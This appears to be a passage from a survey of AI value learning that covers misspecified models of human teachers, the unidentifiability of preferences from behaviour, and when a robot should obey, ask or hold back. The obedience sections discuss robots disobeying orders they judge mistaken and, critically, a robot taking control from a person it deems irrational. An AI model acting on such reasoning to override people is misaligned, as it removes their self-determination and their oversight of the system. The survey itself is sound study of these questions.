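| No perfect feedback | Any piece of data may be wrong | Not directly addressed |
| Uncertain feedback | People can say how sure they are | Missing, but easy to add |
| Reinterpretable feedback | The system can revise what a signal meant | A big failing |
| No perfect loss function | No measure of success is final | Very significantly addressed |
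| Learning at all levels | The system also learns how to learn | Very significantly addressed |
| Sharing between levels | Lessons at one level help at others | Significantly addressed |
| Feedback on the process | People can criticise how the system reached an answer | Significantly addressed |
| Feedback on the whole process | No part of the system is exempt | Somewhat addressed |
| Generalising from such feedback | The system avoids similar faults by itself | Significantly addressed |

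The failure on reinterpretation matters most here. The designer must choose how to translate each piece of feedback into evidence about bundles, and the system cannot revise that choice. If the designer enters a plus as "left was correct", the system can never reinterpret it as the teacher only being kind. Cederborg and Oudeyer's much simpler learner handles this better, at least for the meanings on its list.

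Demski's other main worry is that the starting mix might contain harmful bundles that select innocent-looking but dangerous successors and then disappear. A person who examined the final mix would find nothing to object to, and removing harmful bundles from the starting mix one at a time would not teach the system to recognise others. He suggests defining the system's beliefs directly over mixes that have already settled, but doesn't know how to compute with them.

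One commenter on the post proposed that the system start by assuming that a person is trying to communicate with it, much as Shafto and colleagues' learner does. It could then treat its own source code as a message from its designers and correct errors in the code. Demski replied that this would build in one particular model of communication, which the system might never improve on. The commenter largely agreed.

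In a follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski accepts that designers can't avoid all assumptions. He objects to loss functions because they build in more assumptions than designers intend. A designer means that "good things are roughly in this direction", but the system treats the direction as exact.

Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the agenda in 2021, question the language example because journalism and fiction have different standards of correct usage. They also argue that learning a map from what people say to what they mean restates the problem, since the system needs feedback to learn the map and can't fully trust that feedback either. A single level that accepts criticism of itself would end the regress, but what it learned would depend heavily on its starting beliefs, so two such systems might examine themselves equally carefully and still disagree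 about what a person's feedback meant.

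## Why can no teacher be modelled exactly, and how can a learner cope?

The robot at the junction could recover from a misleading demonstration because the true combination of teacher and goal was on its list from the start. Cederborg argues that a learner with a human teacher never has this advantage. A program can model a simulated teacher perfectly, but no implementable set of models includes a fully accurate model of a human, just as none includes one of a forest or a city.

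Better models of people can reduce this error, but they don't help when very different accounts of what a person wants fit everything the person does. Even a learner with a perfect record of the person's behaviour would have to choose between those accounts.

### Certain of something false

Suppose a robot lays the table with cloth napkins 100 times, and its owner presses the plus button 60 times. The robot considers only two explanations. Either the owner likes cloth napkins and presses plus 80 per cent of the time, or the owner doesn't care about napkins and presses it half the time out of general friendliness. In fact, the owner likes them but doesn't bother much with the button, and presses it 60 per cent of the time.

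The probability of this record is 0.5¹⁰⁰ if the owner doesn't care and 0.8⁶⁰ × 0.2⁴⁰ if they are the keen presser. The first is about 4,700 times as large as the second. A robot that started with even odds is now almost certain that the owner doesn't care. Both explanations are false, and the one the robot favours is also wrong about the napkins. Another 100 tries with the same result would raise the odds to about 22 million to 1.

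Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another. As data accumulate, the learner settles on the one whose predictions are closest to the truth, even if none is close. In this example, the conclusion changes when the owner's rate of pluses passes 66 per cent, so two owners with nearly the same habit can leave the robot almost certain of opposite things. After 650 pluses in 1,000 tries, the odds are about 4 million to 1 that the owner doesn't care, but after 670 they are about 275,000 to 1 that the owner likes the napkins.

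A designer can make the robot more cautious by having it count each press as a tenth of a press. The odds after 100 tries are then only 2.3 to 1, but after 1,000 they are back at 4,700 to 1. The designer could also add more hypotheses. If the robot considers every pressing rate equally likely under both explanations, it no longer makes this mistake, but it also learns nothing from 60 pluses in 100 about whether the owner likes the napkins.

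Cederborg warns that some standard remedies for overfitting, in which a model fits its data too closely and then predicts badly, don't work here because they require the correct answer to be among the hypotheses. He adapts a thought experiment in which a person writes down a set of values and seals the text in an envelope. An agent must act on those values without ever reading the text. It may still act fairly sensibly, since people are much more likely to write some things than others. Cederborg suggests that similar general knowledge could protect a learner from trusting a detailed but inaccurate teacher model, though he doesn't turn the idea into a method.

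### What a model of a person leaves out

A learner can easily miss a person's limitations. Suppose someone keeps their passwords on notes beside the computer because they can't remember them all. Another person who reads the notes understands this at once, but a learner that assumes people have perfect memories might conclude that the owner wants visitors to have the passwords. In another of Cederborg's examples, someone buys a gym card for a month instead of a year because they doubt their motivation will last. The preferences a learner infers from an action therefore depend on what it thinks the person is capable of.

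Even when a learner allows for a teacher's limitations, some of the teacher's actions may still be mistakes. Someone who writes passwords on paper because of a poor memory, for example, may have overlooked a better option. The learner then has to work out how much of the behaviour is due to poor memory and how much is a mistake, possibly before it has inferred the person's goal.

A model that works well at first can also become less accurate. Cederborg imagines a robot that runs errands in a city and has learned not to get in the way of cars. Every car it saw in training had a combustion engine, so its concept of a car includes one. When electric cars arrive, it steps out in front of them. The same failure can also happen without any change in the street, if the robot finds out that some of the cars it already knew were electric. A person would adjust the concept or the rule without much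 thought. The robot needs some other protection, such as checking with its teacher when it enters a new environment or learns something that changes its concepts.

### One routine, five explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set these problems aside by giving the learner complete knowledge of a person's policy. They describe the person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into the policy π:

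p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. The learner knows the person's policy π and has to work out both p and the reward function R, which is like trying to work out two numbers from their sum alone.

Every evening a man sets his alarm for six, and every morning he switches it off and sleeps until eight. Most people would say he wants to get up early but is weak-willed in the morning. Other pairs of planner and reward fit his behaviour equally well, and a robot that acted on them would treat him very differently.

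| How he plans | What he wants | What a robot serving this want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly in the evening, weakly in the morning | To get up at six | Help him up |
| Always takes the best action | To do exactly what he does | Keep the routine going |
| Always takes the worst action | To avoid everything he does | Stop him setting the alarm and stop him sleeping in |
| Follows a routine, whatever he wants | Nothing | Anything at all |
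| Mistakes every want for its opposite, then plans as in the top row | Not to get up at six | Keep him in bed |

Watching him for longer can't rule out any row, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation, including what he says. If he says he wishes he could get up at six, the row in which he follows a routine counts saying so as part of the routine.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a very short proof that behaviour alone excludes no reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. They combine this with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that hedging can't protect a robot well if it has no information about the reward. Whatever the robot does, it loses at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other −1, and the robot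 doesn't know which is which. Choosing the wrong action loses 2 compared with choosing the right one. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists who have too many explanations often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that this doesn't favour the sensible account of the man with the alarm:

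1. Any pair that fits his behaviour can generate it, by running the planner on the reward. No such pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few more lines turn that shortest program into one of the odd pairs. For the man who always takes the best action, they would be "give 1 point to whatever this program does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the most points".
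3. The odd pairs are therefore among the shortest that fit.
4. A few lines also reverse both the planner and the reward, so the man who wants to get up is about as simple to describe as his mirror image in the bottom row.

The usual simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so a few extra lines of code can matter. But which of the two mirror-image explanations has the shorter program may depend on the programming language, which has nothing to do with the man.

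These steps don't rule out that the sensible pair is just as short as the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer, and give arguments but no proof. A sensible account has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and may change their own answers when someone argues with them. An account of a person's biases therefore seems to contain many choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour, and haven't found one.

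These arguments show that the sensible account is complicated, but they would also need to show that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the behaviour. If brains work by pursuing goals with certain flaws, a description of those goals and flaws could be the shortest program. A similar argument would count against physics. Anyone can replace laws and starting conditions with a single "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

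The comparison with physics fails in one respect. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, if two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either. But it matters a great deal to the man with the alarm whether the robot gets him up or keeps him in bed. The objection therefore weakens the conjecture but does not remove the mirror image.

A designer could exclude the mirror image, and the other odd rows, by hand. One proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which rules out a trivial planner or an empty reward. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that new combinations would pass this test. For example, the man might follow a routine and want nothing on weekdays, then want exactly what he does at weekends. The designer could end up excluding strange explanations one at a time until they had more or less written down the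 sensible one.

### What people assume about one another

People do manage to judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their result applies to people as much as to machines. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

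Many of the learners in earlier sections already have assumptions about people built in. The Boltzmann formula assumes that people tend towards what is better for them, which rules out someone who always takes the worst action. A learner that treats a grimace as a sign of a failed shot assumes that people dislike failing. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues start from the observation that people can recognise a goal even when someone's actions fail to reach it. Their program models a person as a planner who searches a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again. This lets it infer goals from mistaken actions as well as good ones, but the assumption about planning comes from the designers, not from the data.

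Information about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one possible hand could beat hers. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare cards and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he holds the one better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, although the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

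If Alice were a program, we could check whether her decision used her cards or Bob's behaviour, assuming that a variable named "Bob's behaviour" really represents Bob's behaviour. Nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain. With a human Alice, we would more naturally see what she does when she already knows Bob's hand, but drawing a conclusion from that would again require assumptions about how people pursue what they want.

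Asking the teacher has limits too. Lang and Forré point out that people may lack full access to their own values, so even someone who fully understood a situation might be unable to say exactly how good it was.

### Predicting people and knowing what they want

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on program length. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because a real learner has neither the computing power nor the table, but he considers even this version far from solved.

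Christiano points out that improving a model of a person in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate, at best lets a machine do what that person would do. To do better, the machine needs information about which parts of the person's behaviour to discard as mistakes. That information comes from the model of the person's errors, which Christiano therefore calls "the main affair".

Christiano also doubts that a list of human imperfections would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and evolution shaped their brains for reproduction. If someone found a principled answer to what the brain optimises, it might well be "reproductive success", which few people would want a robot to pursue for them. Cognitive science might eventually solve the problem, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question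 was not well defined.

This is less of a problem in narrow tasks. When someone drives somewhere, their goal is usually clear, and a simple model of their errors is accurate enough. Christiano doubts that this approach would extend to designing a city, running a company or setting policy, because the consequences of such decisions aren't confined to a simple domain.

Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce machines that predict people fairly well, but such progress wouldn't close the gap he describes. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* draws the same distinction by comparison with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes how we treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict it. Treating someone as having preferences in order to satisfy those preferences has a different purpose, and predicting someone well doesn't show that we have found the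 right preferences.

An accurate simulation of a person might still have a use that a table of past behaviour lacks. A cleaning robot could tell a simulated owner about the dust under the rug and see whether they object, which comes close to Cederborg and Oudeyer's idea of informed preferences. However, a record of the real owner contains few occasions when somebody told them such things, so the simulation would have to be accurate where it had the least data. Its answers would also need interpreting, because an accurate simulation of the man with the alarm would reproduce both his promise to get up the next day and his sleeping until eight.

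### When a strange order is a reason to obey

A learner that can't model its teacher exactly still has to act, and the choice is hardest when the teacher orders something that seems wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can follow or ignore each one. The robot and the person want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of it matters, and the robot learns about this from the orders.

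A robot that always obeys does only as well as the person's orders. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that acts on what it has inferred about their preferences can do better. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are less reliable evidence.

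All this assumes that the robot has the right model. Milli and colleagues found that a robot which infers preferences by maximum likelihood behaves the same even if it is wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. Errors in the model's features matter more. If the model lacks a feature the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes features that don't matter to the person, the robot obeys more often than it should, but still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend using a more complex model when in doubt.

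Suppose a robot can carry a tray through the house by three routes, and its model describes each route only by speed and smoothness. The first route is fast and smooth, the second is slow and bumpy, and the third is halfway between them in both respects. The owner orders the third. No weighting of speed and smoothness makes that route better than both of the others, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. In fact, the owner chose it because a baby is asleep beside each of the other two routes, which the robot's model leaves out.

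The robot can detect that its model is missing features. After a single order, maximum likelihood picks the preferences that make that order most probable, and these make the ordered action the best one if any preferences can. A robot with the right features should therefore nearly always agree with the first order it receives. If it disagrees, that is evidence that its list of features is incomplete. Milli and colleagues make the robot obey more in that case, because the owner's apparent irrationality is then probably due to a gap in the robot's model.

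A robot that is too confident about its owner's irrationality also poses a risk. In what Armstrong and Mindermann call the darker side of Milli and colleagues' argument, a robot that serves people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from anyone who pursues them badly. A robot that was sure the man wanted to get up at six might arrange his life so that he had no choice. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nothing in their own mathematics represents a person's self-determination.

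### When it is a reason to hold back

Cederborg agrees that a gap in the robot's model of the person's preferences is a reason for it to obey more. But the robot may also have misunderstood the order, which is a reason to obey less. The robot can have trouble telling these two problems apart, because in either case the order makes no sense to it.

For example, suppose a robot interprets its owner's instruction as "bin the letters on the desk". The owner may have a reason to throw them away that the robot can't represent, or may have said "bring". Binning the letters is worth 1 if the owner meant it and −20 if they didn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot can't ask, it should obey only if the probability that it misheard is below about 5 per cent. Now suppose it can ask and then do what the owner meant, which is also worth 1, but asking reduces the total by 0.1. It should then ask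 unless the probability that it misheard is below about half a per cent.

Asking is attractive here because it resolves both kinds of doubt. Cederborg suggests that the learner and the teacher try to identify the source of a misunderstanding together, as people do in conversation. He gives a similar example of a teacher who takes a tool out of a robot's hand. The teacher may want the robot to stop or may just need the tool, and their expression might help the robot tell which.

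A learner can also rely on the signals it understands best and ignore others. Cederborg notes that it would be extremely hard to build a complete account of what facial expressions mean, but that a robot needs only a few expressions it can recognise reliably and interpret reasonably well. Designers can avoid set-ups where a person's demonstrations make sense only given a limitation the robot doesn't know about.

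### When should a learner ask?

Cohen and colleagues have also designed an imitation learner that asks its teacher for help when it is uncertain. Their guarantee requires the true teacher to be among the learner's hypotheses. To see why this matters, suppose the robot with the napkins asks its owner about them until one of its two explanations is 95 per cent likely. With 21 pluses in the first 35 tries, it reaches that threshold, concludes that the owner doesn't care, and stops asking.

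The robot could instead check whether its favoured explanation fits the record on its own. But someone who pressed plus at random half the time would produce 21 or more pluses in 35 tries about once in six cases, so the record gives no clear reason for doubt yet. The chance of 120 or more pluses in 200 tries is only about three in a thousand, which gives the robot good reason to doubt both of its explanations. By then it has been confidently wrong for 165 tries. A learner that asks only when its hypotheses disagree will therefore ask too rarely. It needs other reasons to ask, such as a new situation or a decision that would be hard to reverse.

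The robot can also learn which napkins its owner prefers without an exact model of how the owner uses the button. It can switch from cloth to paper for a while and see whether pluses become less frequent. If they fall from 60 in 100 to 40 in 100, the owner probably prefers cloth, whatever the reason for the exact numbers. This conclusion still rests on the normative assumption that the owner presses plus more often for things they like.
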